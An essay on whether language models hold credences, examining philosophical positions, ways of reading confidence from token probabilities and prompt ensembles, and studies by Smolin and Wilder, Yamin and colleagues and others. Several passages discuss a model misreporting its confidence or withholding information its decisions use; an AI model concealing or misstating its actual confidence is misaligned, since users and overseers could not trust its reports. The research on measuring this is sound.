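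Unlike a simple mentalist, Lewis treated a person's whole system of beliefs and desires as the basic unit and required only that people be near enough to rational. On his view, there need not be a separate inner state for each belief, and somewhat different answers to four wordings don't show that a language model has no credence about the lakes. But "near enough" has no exact boundary, so it is hard to say how different the answers would have to be to show that.

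In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) holds a view he calls mild realism. He compares beliefs to centers of gravity, which are useful in physics although nobody could find one by taking an object apart. To explain in what sense such things are real, he prints 900 dots that form five black bars, and adds random noise. One can describe the picture dot by dot or, if there isn't too much noise, more briefly as five bars with a list of exceptions. For Dennett, a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than the full list.

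Suppose that a researcher asks a language model about 500 propositions, using the same four wordings for each, and records 2,000 log-odds. A Rasch-style model describes them with one number for each proposition and one for each wording, 504 in all. If the errors are small, this description is much shorter than the list of log-odds, and by Dennett's standard the pattern is real. But this standard is easy to meet, because a network of mutually supporting answers or a selection effect could produce the same 2,000 numbers, and so the same short description. It would also be useful to learn that the language model answers "yes" too often, but that general tendency is not a belief about what any particular proposition describes.

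Dennett holds that beliefs are patterns in behavior, whereas a strong realist holds that they are internal states that cause actions. *Mild realism, causation, and folk psychology* (1995) argues that we lack sufficient reason to accept strong realism or to think that everyday talk of beliefs depends on it. Examining a language model's activations might give us sufficient reason to accept strong realism about its beliefs.

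There might also be inner representations without inner numbers. *How can representationalism accommodate degrees of belief?* (2021) proposes that degrees of belief involve a person's dispositions to form representations. A language model might then contain nothing that corresponds to 0.75, but tend to represent Baikal as the deeper lake when the subject comes up.

### Three claims about attributions

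Keeling and Street defend separate claims about what researchers mean when they attribute credences to language models, whether those credences exist, and whether anyone can measure them.

They argue that researchers who attribute confidence to a language model mostly mean it literally. Researchers attribute confidence in claims about films and history, not just in claims about text, so a statement about a model's confidence is not shorthand for the probability of the next token. Nor does it usually mean just a useful number. Many of the researchers say they want to build honest models, and some point out that a model could give well-calibrated probabilities (so that 80 per cent of the statements to which it gives 0.8 are true) merely by imitating a well-calibrated person. That distinction makes sense only if the model's own confidence is something beyond the probabilities it gives. This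 is good evidence about researchers who care about honesty, but someone who averages a model's answers only to get better forecasts need not mean confidence literally.

Keeling and Street think it is plausible that language models have credences, but that the evidence is inconclusive. They mean credences in the mentalist sense, as the same kind of state that people have. This is possible only if a state's function makes it a credence and both brains and computers can have states with that function. One could then argue that language models have credences because credences best explain what the models can do. For example, a model can move around a simulated environment using text commands and then describe its layout, perhaps because it has degrees of confidence about where things are. Keeling and Street reply that the model might instead rely on statistical patterns in language.

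They give more weight to studies in which researchers trained a small classifier, called a probe, to predict from a model's activations whether a statement is true. The probes did better than chance, so the activations carry information about truth. But the state that carries this information need not be a belief. In principle, it could be a desire that happens to correlate with truth. Even if it is a belief, it might not come in degrees.

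The third claim is that the usual measurements may not track credences even if they exist. The program draws each token at random, so the percentage a model states is one of several it could have stated. Asking a hundred times shows how often the model gives each answer, but those frequencies depend on the user's settings. One is the temperature, a number that divides every token's score before the program turns the scores into probabilities. If "yes" has probability 0.80 and "no" has 0.20 at a temperature of 1, "yes" has 0.94 at a temperature of 0.5 and 0.67 at a temperature of 2. Another setting restricts the draw to the fewest tokens whose combined probability reaches a threshold. With a threshold of 0.75 and a temperature of 1, the model would answer "yes" every time.

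Changing the temperature changes how often a model gives each answer, but presumably not its credence about two lakes. Keeling and Street suggest using a temperature of 1, the usual value in training, and no restriction on the tokens. They add that even then, nobody has explained why the frequencies should match the credence. In people, the two often shouldn't match. Someone who is 75 per cent sure that Baikal is deeper, and has to answer yes or no, will normally say "yes" every time, not three times in four.

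### From tokens to propositions

Reading the probabilities directly avoids sampling, but they apply to tokens, whereas a credence concerns a proposition. Keeling and Street look for a bridge principle, a rule for inferring credences from token probabilities. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a language model gives these probabilities to the possible first tokens of its answer about the lakes.

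| Token | Probability |
|---|---|
| Yes | 0.40 |
| yes | 0.10 |
| Sure | 0.05 |
| No | 0.12 |
| no | 0.03 |
| Probably | 0.25 |
| All others, such as "triangle" | 0.05 |

The simple bridge principle equates the credence with the probability of "Yes", which is 0.40. It fails because "yes" and "Sure" give the same answer as "Yes", and there is no reason to count only "Yes".

Under the additive principle, the credence in the proposition is the total probability of all the tokens that mean yes, which is 0.55. The tokens that mean no total 0.15. A credence in a proposition and a credence in its denial should add up to 1, but these add up to 0.70 because the model also gives some probability to other tokens.

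The normalized principle is the rescaling that researchers commonly use, applied to every token that means yes or no:

credence = 0.55 / (0.55 + 0.15) = 0.79

We can leave out "triangle" because it doesn't express any view about the lakes, but "Probably" does express one, so we can't leave it out for the same reason. If we count "Probably" as a yes, the credence is 0.80/0.95, or 0.84. If we take it to express 60 per cent confidence, the credence is 0.74. Keeling and Street point out that we now have two scales, the probability of a word and the degree of confidence the word expresses, and no obvious way to combine them.

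A researcher can make this problem much smaller by telling the model to answer only "yes" or "no". If it complies, hardly any probability is left for other words, and the additive and normalized principles nearly agree. The instruction doesn't address Keeling and Street's last objection, that the probabilities depend on how one phrases the question. With our four wordings, the normalized principle would assign the same model a credence of 0.90 on the first and 0.60 on the fourth. Any principle that uses one wording arbitrarily privileges it over the rest.

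Averaging over wordings seems to be the natural remedy. Keeling and Street mention something like it in a note, but say that we would need a separate reason to expect the combined answers to reflect the model's credence. Averaging also doesn't remove the arbitrary choice, because someone has to choose the wordings. The mean log-odds for our four wordings corresponds to 0.77. If we add three close variants of the fourth wording, and each also gives 0.60, the figure falls to 0.70. Either list will do for a summary, but anyone who says that 0.77 is the better estimate must explain what it estimates and how the answers to each wording depend on it.

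### Linking internal states to attitudes

A propositional attitude is a relation to a proposition, such as believing it, wanting it to be true, or having a credence of 0.25 in it. Chalmers describes propositional interpretability, the project of explaining an AI system in terms of these attitudes by studying its internal mechanisms. Ideally, it would produce a thought log, a running list of the system's attitudes. His example is a chess program, whose log might include a judgment, held with credence 0.8, that moving the queen to f8 will win.

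Writing that entry requires identifying the proposition (that this move will win), the attitude (judging it, as opposed to wanting it or supposing it for the sake of argument) and the degree (0.8). Philosophers use the name psychosemantic theory for a theory that derives these from physical or computational facts. Nobody has a complete one, but most candidates rely on two ideas. The first is that a state represents something if it carries information about it, meaning that the two reliably occur together. Some neurons, for instance, represent edges at a certain angle because they fire when such edges are in view. The second is that a state represents something through its use, by driving behavior appropriate to that thing.

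Researchers who trained a neural network to play the board game Othello checked for both information and use. They found that a probe could tell from the activations which squares held black pieces, which is evidence that the activations carry this information. They then altered the activations so that a black piece on a particular square would register as white, and the network made moves that suited the altered board, which is evidence that it uses the information. Chalmers thinks this makes a stronger case for attitudes than the probe alone. But a piece is either on a square or not, so the experiment concerns all-or-nothing representations, and Chalmers says it isn't obvious how to extend probes to probabilities. A theory of credence would also have to explain what makes an internal state a credence of 0.75 instead of 0.6.

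Chalmers also offers realists a weaker claim. A thermostat can represent the temperature as 60 degrees and have a goal of 70 without having a mind. One can define generalized attitudes that a system has if its states play the right roles, whether or not it is conscious or has a mental life. So a realist about a language model's credence needn't agree with the researchers described by Keeling and Street who take it to be the same kind of state as a person's credence.

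### Six commitments

Even this more modest realist must make six claims about the model's credence that Baikal is deeper than Tanganyika, and each of them could be wrong.

A realist must claim that the credence exists before anyone asks about it. The weights fix the model's answer to every possible question in advance, and the realist claims that they also fix a stance on the lakes, which the question brings out. The alternative is that the question itself produces the confidence. To check, a researcher could ask the same questions about two lakes with made-up names. The model has no information about these, so its answers should be close to even odds. If they are as confident as the answers about Baikal, and as steady across wordings, then a steady 0.77 for Baikal is not evidence that the model had a stance before it was asked.

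A realist must also claim that different wordings reflect one value, although each may distort it. The wordings should then rank propositions in much the same order. Suppose the first wording makes the model more confident about the lakes than about the Nile being longer than the Amazon, and the fourth does the reverse. An odd phrase could cause one reversal, but if reversals are common, there is no shared value, and the average is an index, like status calculated from income and education. This test applies only to wordings that carry the same evidence. The question "Is it really true that Baikal is deeper?" hints that the answer may be no, so the model could reasonably become less confident.

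The realist must claim that the shared value causes the answers and doesn't merely correlate with them. The realist predicts that if a researcher raised the credence and changed nothing else, the answers to all four wordings would rise. If the researcher strengthens the activations that seem to carry the credence and no answer changes, those activations contain information that the model doesn't use in answering. If only the answer to the first wording changes, the researcher has found a cause of that answer but not a common cause of all four.

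A credence also has to guide behavior other than answers to direct questions. A model with a credence of 0.77 should pay up to $77 for the $100 bet on Baikal. If it has to order a cable long enough to lower a camera to the bottom of either lake, it should usually plan for Baikal's depth. Chalmers thinks the link to action is plausibly part of what it is to believe and desire, since such attitudes are useful largely because they let us predict what a system will do. If a model bets as though the odds were even while its answers average 0.77, the realist might say it is bad at betting. But if it also plans for the wrong lake and gives bad advice to travelers, the 0.77 describes only how it answers one type of question.

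A realist must claim that the credence concerns the proposition, not the answer token. One test is to ask both whether Baikal is deeper than Tanganyika and whether Tanganyika is deeper than Baikal, since a belief that Baikal is deeper calls for "yes" to the first question and "no" to the second. Suppose that the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.80 on the first question and 0.60 on the second, which are log-odds of 1.39 and 0.41. If a bias toward "yes" adds the same amount to both log-odds, while the belief raises the first and lowers the second by equal amounts, the belief contributes half their difference, 0.49, and the bias contributes half their sum, 0.90. The model's credence that Baikal is deeper would then be 0.62, not 0.80. If both probabilities were 0.80, the bias alone would explain them.

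A state can also be tied to words in less obvious ways. Chalmers discusses an experiment in which researchers edited a model so that it completed "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Rome". The edited model also advised people to fly to Rome to see the tower, as we would expect if its belief had changed. But when prompted with "Rome has a tower called", it did not name the Eiffel Tower, even though the prompt concerns the same proposition.

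Finally, a realist must claim that the sizes of a model's credences are meaningful, as well as their order. Squaring a set of credences, for example, leaves the ranking of propositions from least to most certain unchanged. If that ranking is all there is, a credence of 0.77 means only that the model is surer of Baikal than of some things and less sure than of others. The sizes matter when an agent has to weigh credences against something else. If a model has credences of 0.9 in one proposition and 0.6 in another, it might have to choose between a bet that pays $65 if the first is true and one that pays $100 if the second is. If it doesn't care about risk, it should take the second bet, which is worth $60 to it, over the first, which is worth $58.50. Squaring the credences to 0.81 and 0.36 keeps their order but changes which bet it should take, because the first would then be worth $52.65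 and the second $36.

It would count against this commitment if no single set of numbers fit the model's choices, even though the model always ranked propositions in the same order. The commitment doesn't require that the model contain the number 0.77, or that 0 to 1 be the only correct scale. *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory* calls the view that there is at most one correct set of numbers "numerical realism", and rejects it in favor of "structural realism". On that view, the real part is the structure that different scales share, including how credences trade off against the value of outcomes.

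### Weights, activations and the effect of asking

These commitments leave open where in the model the credence is, and the two obvious places, the weights and the activations, each cause trouble. Keeling and Street presume that if language models have credences, their weights encode them. Chalmers distinguishes dispositional attitudes, such as a sleeping person's belief that Paris is the capital of France, from occurrent ones, such as a judgment someone is making at the moment. In a neural network, the weights would encode dispositional attitudes, and the activations would encode occurrent ones.

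A credence in the weights would exist before any question and would be the same for every wording, as the realist wants. But if the prompt includes a new survey which finds that Tanganyika is deeper after all, the model's answers will probably change even though the weights stay the same. A credence in the activations could respond to the survey and directly cause the answer in that run, but it would not exist until the run began. Four wordings also need four runs, so there would be four credences, and 0.77 would be their average instead of an estimate of a single credence.

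Chalmers takes a similar view of cases where a system's verdict depends on the prompt. The system seems to make different judgments at different times and to have no stable belief. Chalmers compares this to what the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel calls in-between believing, where a person has no definite belief but perhaps has different ones in different contexts.

The most defensible realist claim is that the weights fix how confident the model will be on any given evidence, and the activations in each run carry the resulting credence. Wordings that provide the same evidence should then lead to nearly the same internal value, even though the activations differ in other respects. This weakens the first commitment, since only the tendency to arrive at a certain value exists before the question. The second commitment becomes a claim about what happens inside separate runs, which a researcher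 can check by comparing their activations.

The realist still has to say whether a wording measures the credence or changes it. A cold thermometer in a large lake gives a slightly wrong reading, but in a small cup of tea it also cools the tea. The fourth wording might produce an answer of 0.60 because it distorts the report of a credence of 0.77, or because it changes the credence itself to 0.60. To find out, a researcher could follow the first or the fourth wording, in the same prompt, with a neutral question about how much the model would pay for the $100 bet on Baikal. If it offers about $90 after the first wording and $60 after the fourth, the wordings have changed its credence. If it offers about $77 after both, they affect only the direct answers. The researcher should leave the model's direct answer out of the prompt, because a "yes" there may influence the offer.

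If the wording of a question changes the credence, the ensemble estimate averages states that the researcher created by asking. It might still be useful, but adding more wordings would not bring it closer to the credence the model had before it was asked.

### What the weaker positions keep

A mentalist needs all six commitments. The other positions keep some of them in a looser form and drop the rest.

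| Commitment | Lewis | Dennett | Behaviorist | Instrumentalist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exists before the question | Yes | As a pattern in behavior | As a tendency to choose | Dropped |
| Wordings share one value | Near enough | Near enough | If choices are consistent | Only if it helps prediction |
| Causes the answers | Yes, as part of a whole system | Dropped | Dropped | Dropped |
| Guides other behavior | Yes | Predicts it | Summarizes it | Only where tested |
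| Concerns the proposition | Yes | Yes | Yes | Optional |
| Scale carries more than an order | Yes | If it improves prediction | By convention | If it improves prediction |

The causal commitment makes the most practical difference. Without it, we would have no reason to expect that editing a model's activations in one place would change its answers to every wording of a question. A behaviorist can fit new credences to whatever choices the model makes after the edit, but could not have predicted those choices.

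An instrumentalist who drops all six commitments can still use the ensemble estimate to make predictions. Smolin and Wilder used one latent number per case to predict responses to new prompts, and concluded that highly capable models are usefully described as holding beliefs. An instrumentalist can accept this with the stress on "usefully". The estimate can also help predict whether Baikal is in fact deeper. A researcher could collect a thousand checkable propositions for which the estimate is close to 0.77 and count how many are true. If 700 are, the researcher can report 0.70 for similar propositions.

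But the instrumentalist can't say that the language model is hiding its confidence. Suppose a model tells a user that it is 50 per cent sure about the lakes, and its ensemble estimate is 0.77. A realist can say that the model may have misreported its credence, whereas an instrumentalist sees two outputs that disagree, neither of which is the model's real credence. Someone who wants to train a model to be honest about its confidence therefore needs to accept at least part of what the realist claims.

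The instrumentalist also has less reason to trust the estimate in new conditions. Dietrich and List distinguish paramorphic models, which describe the observed behavior correctly but not the process behind it, from homeomorphic models, which describe both correctly. Both kinds can predict equally well while the prompts resemble those the researcher has already tried. But if developers train the language model further, or give it tasks in which nobody asks about the lakes directly, a number that only summarized its old answers may stop predicting anything, and the researcher would have to fit it again.

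## What answers to many prompts can show

A researcher who has only a language model's answers is in much the same position as a psychologist who has only completed tests. But nothing carries over from one conversation with the model to the next, so the researcher can ask a question again as if for the first time, and answers from separate conversations cannot influence one another. The researcher can therefore check some assumptions about a latent variable that psychologists have to accept without testing.

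### Washing Mr. Brown's brain

The brainwashing that Lord and Novick imagined goes back to the sociologist Paul Lazarsfeld. In 1959 he described repeatedly asking a Mr. Brown whether he favored the United Nations, and washing his brain after each answer. Without the brainwashing the answers would not be independent because, as Borsboom notes, people who take a test many times learn, get tired and become familiar with the procedure.

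Starting a fresh conversation keeps a language model's earlier answers from affecting its later ones, provided that the program carries no notes over. Economists find that asking people to state a belief can change what they choose next. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, avoided this problem by asking language models for probabilities and for decisions in separate conversations.

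To learn whether a latent variable works the same way within one proposition as it does between propositions, a researcher has to keep the proposition the same and change something else, not just repeat the question. Raymond Cattell did something similar with people in the 1950s by testing one person many times and analyzing which scores rose and fell together. With a language model, a researcher can add evidence to the prompt, or have the model continue from a different line of reasoning, and check whether its answers to all the wordings of the proposition move together.

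### A common cause without a single number

For a given model and settings, let p₁(x) be the probability of "yes" to one wording of a question about proposition x, and p₂(x) the probability of "yes" to another wording. Each conversation uses its own random draws, so

P("yes" to both | x) = p₁(x) p₂(x)

The answers are locally independent once the proposition is held fixed. Psychologists have to assume local independence, but here it follows from how the program runs. Any correlation between the answers must therefore come from differences between propositions, just as two test items can be correlated only because a group mixes people of high and low ability.

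The separate conversations share the model's weights, the proposition, and any evidence in the prompt. The answers therefore have a common cause, which is whatever the weights do with that proposition. But this cause may be as complicated as the answers. With sixteen wordings, it could be a list of sixteen unrelated probabilities for each proposition. A realist about credence needs a single number for each proposition that determines all sixteen probabilities, with every probability rising as the number rises.

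Suppose two of four wordings draw on how familiar a claim is from the training text, and the other two draw on depths the model has stored for each lake. Familiar claims tend to be true, so these two quantities might correlate at 0.5. If all the loadings are 0.8, wordings that draw on the same quantity correlate at 0.64, and those that draw on different quantities correlate at 0.32. All six correlations are positive, even though no single quantity produced the answers.

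A researcher can detect this by comparing products of correlations. Let rᵢⱼ be the correlation between wordings i and j. If one factor produced all the correlations, r₁₂ × r₃₄ would equal r₁₃ × r₂₄, because each would be the product of all four loadings. In this example, the products are 0.41 and 0.10.

A network reading can't apply to answers from separate conversations, but it could apply inside the model. Within one run, the components of a neural network affect one another, and a group of them might together produce "yes" without any one of them representing a credence. Links could also form during training. If developers train a model to say "yes" to one wording, the weight changes may also make "yes" more likely for other wordings. Over many such changes, unrelated answers could become correlated, much as abilities do during childhood in the mutualism model. The links would no longer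 operate when a researcher tested the model, but the weights would preserve their effects. Because network and latent variable models can fit the same answers, a latent variable model's good fit would not rule out this history.

### Sixteen prompts and one number

Smolin and Wilder tested whether one number per case is enough to predict a language model's answers to very different prompts. In the medical task, a model read a patient's profile, including details such as age, diabetes and body mass index, and judged whether the patient had chronic kidney disease. In the Werewolf task, it read the transcript of a game in which some players are secretly werewolves, and judged whether a particular player was one of them. In the scientific task, it read descriptions of two versions of a survey experiment and judged which produced the higher average result.

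Of the sixteen prompts for each case, three asked how likely the event was: as a number, on a five-point scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely", or as a choice between five ranges. The other thirteen asked for a decision. One simply asked, for example, whether to screen the patient. The remaining twelve formed four sets of three, and the prompts in each set should lead to the same decision for anyone who maximizes expected value. One set consisted of these instructions:

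- Screen the patient if the probability of disease is at least 20 per cent.
- Accept or decline a bet that gains 4 points if the patient has the disease and loses 1 point otherwise.
- Decide whether to screen, given that missing a case costs four times as much as screening a healthy patient.

The bet breaks even when 4p = 1 − p, which gives a probability p of 20 per cent. The other sets used gains of 2, 9 and 19 points, which give thresholds of 33.3, 10 and 5 per cent.

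Smolin and Wilder gave each decision prompt its own intercept and slope on z, the latent degree of belief, and assumed that the probability a model states scatters around z. This assumption fixes the scale, which a Rasch-style model leaves open. It also means that if a model always overstates its confidence, the estimate of z will be too high by the same amount.

They used 80 per cent of the cases to estimate how the answer to each prompt depends on z. For the remaining cases, they inferred z from some of a model's answers and used it to predict answers they had held back. In one test they predicted the thirteen decisions from the three judgments of likelihood, and in another they did the reverse.

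One measure of success was how often the predictions correctly ordered pairs of cases on which a model's answers differed. Guessing would score 0.5 and perfect prediction 1. The most capable of the nine models scored between 0.8 and 0.95, and the predictions accounted for 60 to 90 per cent of the variance in their answers. Less capable models scored much lower.

Smolin and Wilder also tested the method on kinds of prompt and fields they had not used to fit it. They estimated the link between belief and decision from two of the three kinds of instruction, such as thresholds and bets, and predicted decisions under the third. Similarly, they fitted the model in two fields and tested it in the third. The predictions remained accurate for the most capable language models but became much worse for weaker ones.

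The most important result for a realist is that Smolin and Wilder's predictions stayed nearly the same when they refitted the model with two latent numbers per case instead of one. Separately replacing the model's straight lines with curves also made little difference. If some prompts had drawn on one quantity and others on another, the version with two numbers should have predicted better. This result is also stronger evidence than agreement between paraphrases, because a request for a probability and an offer of a bet share little wording.

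However, none of the twelve matched decisions used a threshold above one third, so they give little evidence of how a model acts when it is nearly certain. None of the sixteen medical prompts asked how likely it was that the patient was healthy, so the study could not show whether a model's answers depended on the content of the question or on the word it offered as an answer. Smolin and Wilder also kept only cases in which they could read all sixteen answers. That was nearly every case for the strongest models but only 63 per cent of the Werewolf cases for Llama 3.1 70B, an older open model. Its answers may have been less consistent in the discarded cases.

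### How much one stated probability tells

Asking a model for its probability just once would save researchers a great deal of effort. To measure how much predictive performance this would lose, Smolin and Wilder inferred z from the stated probability alone and compared the resulting predictions with those from all the other answers. They counted only the part of each score above 0.5. For instance, if the other answers scored 0.90 and the stated probability scored 0.87, the stated probability would retain 0.37/0.40, or about 92 per cent, of the predictive performance.

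For the best models, the stated probability retained over 90 per cent, but for weak models it retained much less. Asking in many ways therefore adds little for a strong model and more for a weak one. But a weak model's answers fit a single degree of belief less well, so a prompt ensemble helps most where a realist has the least reason to say that it estimates a credence.

Weak models also handled equivalent decisions inconsistently, often needing a higher probability to accept a bet than to act on an equivalent threshold. Such a model might still rank the patients in the same order under both instructions, and Smolin and Wilder suggest that its beliefs come in degrees but are not probabilities. The realist would then be right about the order of the model's credences but not about their size.

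Yamin and colleagues used a stricter test. Suppose a model states a probability of 0.30 for each of many patients but, in separate conversations, diagnoses only some of them with heart disease. If the diagnosed patients turn out to have the disease more often than the others, the model's decisions used information that its stated probability left out. Yamin and colleagues looked for such information in decisions about heart disease, diabetes, and children with fever or persistent crying. They tested DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 Scout, and GPT-5 with both minimal and extensive reasoning.

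Yamin and colleagues found leftover information in all sixteen combinations of model and task. Adding the decision to the stated probability reduced the error in predicting the patient's true condition by an average of 15 per cent for Llama, but by only 5 or 6 per cent for the other models. They conclude that the models have relevant information that they don't communicate when asked for a probability.

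But this could happen even if a model had a single credence and reported it imprecisely. Suppose the credence is 0.40, and the model reports 0.30 in one conversation but makes a decision that reflects 0.40 in another. The decision then carries information that the report lacks. Smolin and Wilder allow for imprecise reports by inferring z from all sixteen answers. For capable models, they found that decisions then added very little information about the true outcome. A failure of Yamin and colleagues' test therefore counts against treating one stated probability as the model's credence, but not against the existence of a credence.

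Yamin and colleagues also used repeated questioning to judge whether a change of wording mattered. In some prompts, they told the models that they would score the stated probability by its squared error, a rule that rewards honest reports. For three of the four models, this changed the probabilities about as much as asking the same question again did, but for Llama the change was much larger. Psychologists have difficulty making this comparison with people, because someone who has answered once may repeat the answer.

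### Changes within one case

Smolin and Wilder also studied how a model's answers to a single case vary, which is close to what Cattell did with a single person. They had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 reason about each case five times without committing to a probability. Each model then continued from each piece of reasoning in five separate runs and stated a probability. About half of the variation in the probabilities for a given case came from differences between the pieces of reasoning.

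Smolin and Wilder then generated twenty pieces of reasoning per case and put all sixteen prompts to the model after each one. Answers that followed the same reasoning generally predicted one another better than answers that followed different reasoning about the same case. Reasoning that raised the model's stated probability, for example, tended to move its decisions in the same direction. They made these predictions with the slopes and intercepts they had already estimated by comparing different cases. The result is some evidence for local homogeneity, because estimates based on differences between cases also helped to predict changes within one case.

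However, the shared cause of the sixteen answers is partly visible text. If a piece of reasoning ends by calling a player very suspicious, each answer may depend on that phrase. The experiment supports a degree of belief within one conversation. This degree of belief varies between pieces of reasoning, so the weights do not fix a single value for every conversation.

### Small changes to a grader's instructions

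For the automated graders that Choi and colleagues studied, the latent variable is the quality of a text or image, θ. The probability that a model will award a grade of at least k is

P(grade ≥ k) = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(θ − βₖ)))

Each version of the grading prompt has its own slope, α, which measures how sharply its grades respond to quality, and its own thresholds, βₖ. A version that makes the model grade strictly has high thresholds, so the researchers can separate its strictness from the quality of the items.

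Choi and colleagues checked seven models for reliability and prompt consistency. Reliability is the share of the variation in the estimated qualities that is not due to uncertainty in the estimates, and 0.7 is the conventional minimum. For prompt consistency, they measured how much the estimated qualities varied among items given the same grade, and compared this figure across the original prompt and versions with typing errors, extra line breaks and synonyms. They accept the figures as consistent if their standard deviation divided by their mean is less than 0.1, as it would be for 0.20, 0.22, 0.18 and 0.20.

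No model met both standards on every criterion. The prompt-consistency figure was usually below 0.30 for texts but ranged from 0.16 to 1.32 for images. The image graders nevertheless had the highest reliability, from 0.80 to 0.96. Choi and colleagues conclude that these graders are sensitive to exact wording but order images reliably once the prompt is fixed.

High reliability is weak evidence that θ is the quality of the images, because the four versions of the prompt share nearly all their words. Whatever the shared wording leads a model to look for will count as quality. The models' grades had almost no correlation with people's on the image tasks, compared with 0.2 to 0.5 on the text tasks. The four versions may therefore have measured something in common other than what people mean by quality.

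Vague instructions caused some of the inconsistency. When GPT-4o graded how natural a conversation sounded, its measured inconsistency fell from 0.28 to 0.01 after the researchers gave it more detailed instructions and had it reason before answering. Different versions of an unclear question can get different answers because each version suggests a different reading. Averaging those answers would mix credences in different propositions.

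Choi and colleagues deliberately made only small changes to the prompt, because they regard a fully reworded prompt as a new measuring instrument that needs its own check. This is sensible for someone who plans to use one fixed grading prompt, but it leaves out the test that matters for a credence. A realist claims that questions about the two lakes measure the same credence even when they share hardly any words.

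### Wise and unwise

Answers to differently worded prompts can agree and still share an error. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) checks for this by asking about the same content in both directions, a method the psychologist Lee Cronbach described in 1946. The study measures how reluctant language models are to endorse an action. The standard question asks whether the action is wise, and three reversed questions ask whether it is unwise or a mistake.

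Seven of the sixteen models kept the same overall stance under all three reversed questions. Five of these seven (three Gemma models, phi-4 and a Mistral model) called an action wise only 19 to 36 per cent of the time, and called it unwise or a mistake 75 to 90 per cent of the time. Their answers were cautious however the question was worded. Another three models reversed their stance under every reversed question. They had seemed cautious because they tended to answer "no", and they did the same with the reversed questions.

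The study also tried five rephrasings that kept the direction of the original question, and at least fifteen of the sixteen models appeared cautious under each of them. A researcher who averaged over these five wordings would therefore have got a steady result for the three models and mistaken a preference for the word "no" for a judgment about the actions. Adding more wordings in the same direction would not help, because each would contain the same bias.

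Reversed questions gave noisier results, and they may not be exact opposites of the originals, since an action that is not wise need not be a mistake. But a disagreement that runs in one direction across many questions is a different problem from random scatter. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, asked two models to rate the same 99 trivia answers under equivalent prompts, and the ratings changed by 0.04 to 0.08 on average. If changes of this size went both ways, they would have little effect on an average over many wordings, but a general tendency to say "no" would remain in the average.

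Meyer and colleagues also found that when DeepSeek Flash was asked in a second call how likely its answers were to be right, it gave an average probability of 0.776, although 91 per cent were right. The confidence it gave along with its answers was much more accurate. They conclude that ways of asking for confidence are not interchangeable measurements of one latent quantity. But a common-cause model allows each wording its own intercept, so it is compatible with different averages, just as two thermometers can measure the same temperature even if one always reads a few degrees low. Two ways of asking that ranked the answers in very different orders would be evidence against a common-cause model.

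### Adding evidence

The structural test, which VanderWeele and Vansteelandt used on life satisfaction, can show whether added evidence affects a language model's answers through a single credence. If it does, the answers must change in proportion to their loadings.

Suppose a researcher has asked a language model about many propositions and estimated that when its credence rises by one unit, the log-odds of "yes" rise by 0.8 under one wording and by 0.4 under another. The researcher then adds to both prompts a survey that found Lake Baikal to be the deeper lake.

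| Wording | Loading | Change expected from a single credence | Change that would reject it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is Lake Baikal deeper than Lake Tanganyika? | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Of Baikal and Tanganyika, is Baikal the deeper lake? | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

If the evidence acts only through the credence and the answer to the question at the top moves by 0.6, the credence must have risen by 0.6/0.8, or 0.75 units. The other answer should then move by 0.75 × 0.4, or 0.3. If it also moved by 0.6, the credence would have had to rise by both 0.75 and 1.5 units, which is impossible, so the evidence must have reached at least one of the answers by some other route.

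The test suits language models better than people. A researcher can give a model the same propositions with and without the evidence, whereas people who died and people who survived differ in many ways. Log-odds have no upper limit, so a confident answer can still move. If the model answers with a single word, the researcher can read the probability directly, which removes sampling error. A model that reasons before it answers needs many runs per prompt, because different reasoning leads to different answers.

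But the loadings come from comparing different propositions, while the evidence changes the model's view of one proposition. The test could therefore fail even if a single credence exists, because the loadings within a proposition may differ from those between propositions. To avoid this, the researcher can ignore the estimated loadings and compare the effects of several pieces of evidence. If there is a single credence and the survey moves the two answers by 0.6 and 0.3, anything else that changes the credence should also move the first answer twice as far as the second. An encyclopedia entry that moved them by 0.4 and 0.6 would contradict a single credence.

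A survey reporting that "Baikal is the deeper lake" may have an extra effect on a question that contains the same phrase. A realist could then still hold that the model has a credence and blame the survey's phrasing for the extra effect, just as a realist about life satisfaction can blame the item about regret. Researchers should therefore vary the phrasing of both the evidence and the question.

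Borsboom describes an even stricter standard. If someone could change Mr. Brown's attitude just enough to raise his chance of a favorable answer from 0.90 to 0.92, they would have the strongest possible evidence that the question measures his attitude. The change is about 0.24 in log-odds. In a Rasch model, it would also have to raise the probability of a favorable answer to a harder question from 0.60 to 0.66. Nobody knows how to do this to Mr. Brown, but a researcher could give a language model progressively stronger evidence until the probability of one answer had moved by the required amount, then check whether the others had moved as the Rasch model predicts.

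Some published experiments come close to the structural test. In *From Evidence to Belief*, Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025) measured the confidence of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o by asking for it, by reading token probabilities and by sampling repeated answers. Some prompts included a passage that reached the right answer only by luck, such as through a guess or a vague memory. With these passages, confidence rose slightly when measured by token probabilities and repeated answers, but stated confidence did not change significantly. If all three measures reflected one credence, they should have moved together, in proportion to their loadings.

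This is only suggestive, because the passages also changed the answers. GPT-3.5 got 67 per cent of one set of science questions right without a passage and 85 per cent with a lucky one. Each measure gives the model's confidence in whatever answer it produced, so in many cases the scores with and without a passage were for different propositions. A proper test would measure confidence in the same proposition under both conditions.

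*Talked Out of the Truth* (2026) reports an experiment in which users pressured models that had given correct answers about images. The researchers tested each question under five pressure conditions, with four wordings of each, and collected 7,134 judged answers. On the log-odds scale, the differences between conditions were 2.1 times as large as the differences between wordings, so the effect of pressure did not come from just one wording. But the overall ratio does not show whether each wording responded in proportion to its loading, as a single latent variable requires.

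### Sixteen doctors and one file

Suppose sixteen doctors from the same medical school separately read one patient's file. Some estimate the chance of kidney disease, others decide whether to screen, and a few accept or decline a bet. Their answers will tend to agree, and if they do the same for 500 patients, a single number for each patient may predict the answers very well. That number describes how ill the patient looks to doctors with this training, not a credence that the sixteen doctors share.

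The sixteen prompts in Smolin and Wilder's study resemble these doctors because each run worked from the same profile without access to the others. A realist can reply that the doctors agree because they each form nearly the same credence, and that runs of one language model are more alike than any two doctors. That may be right, but the answers would also agree if each prompt led the model to combine the patient's age and medical history differently but with similar results.

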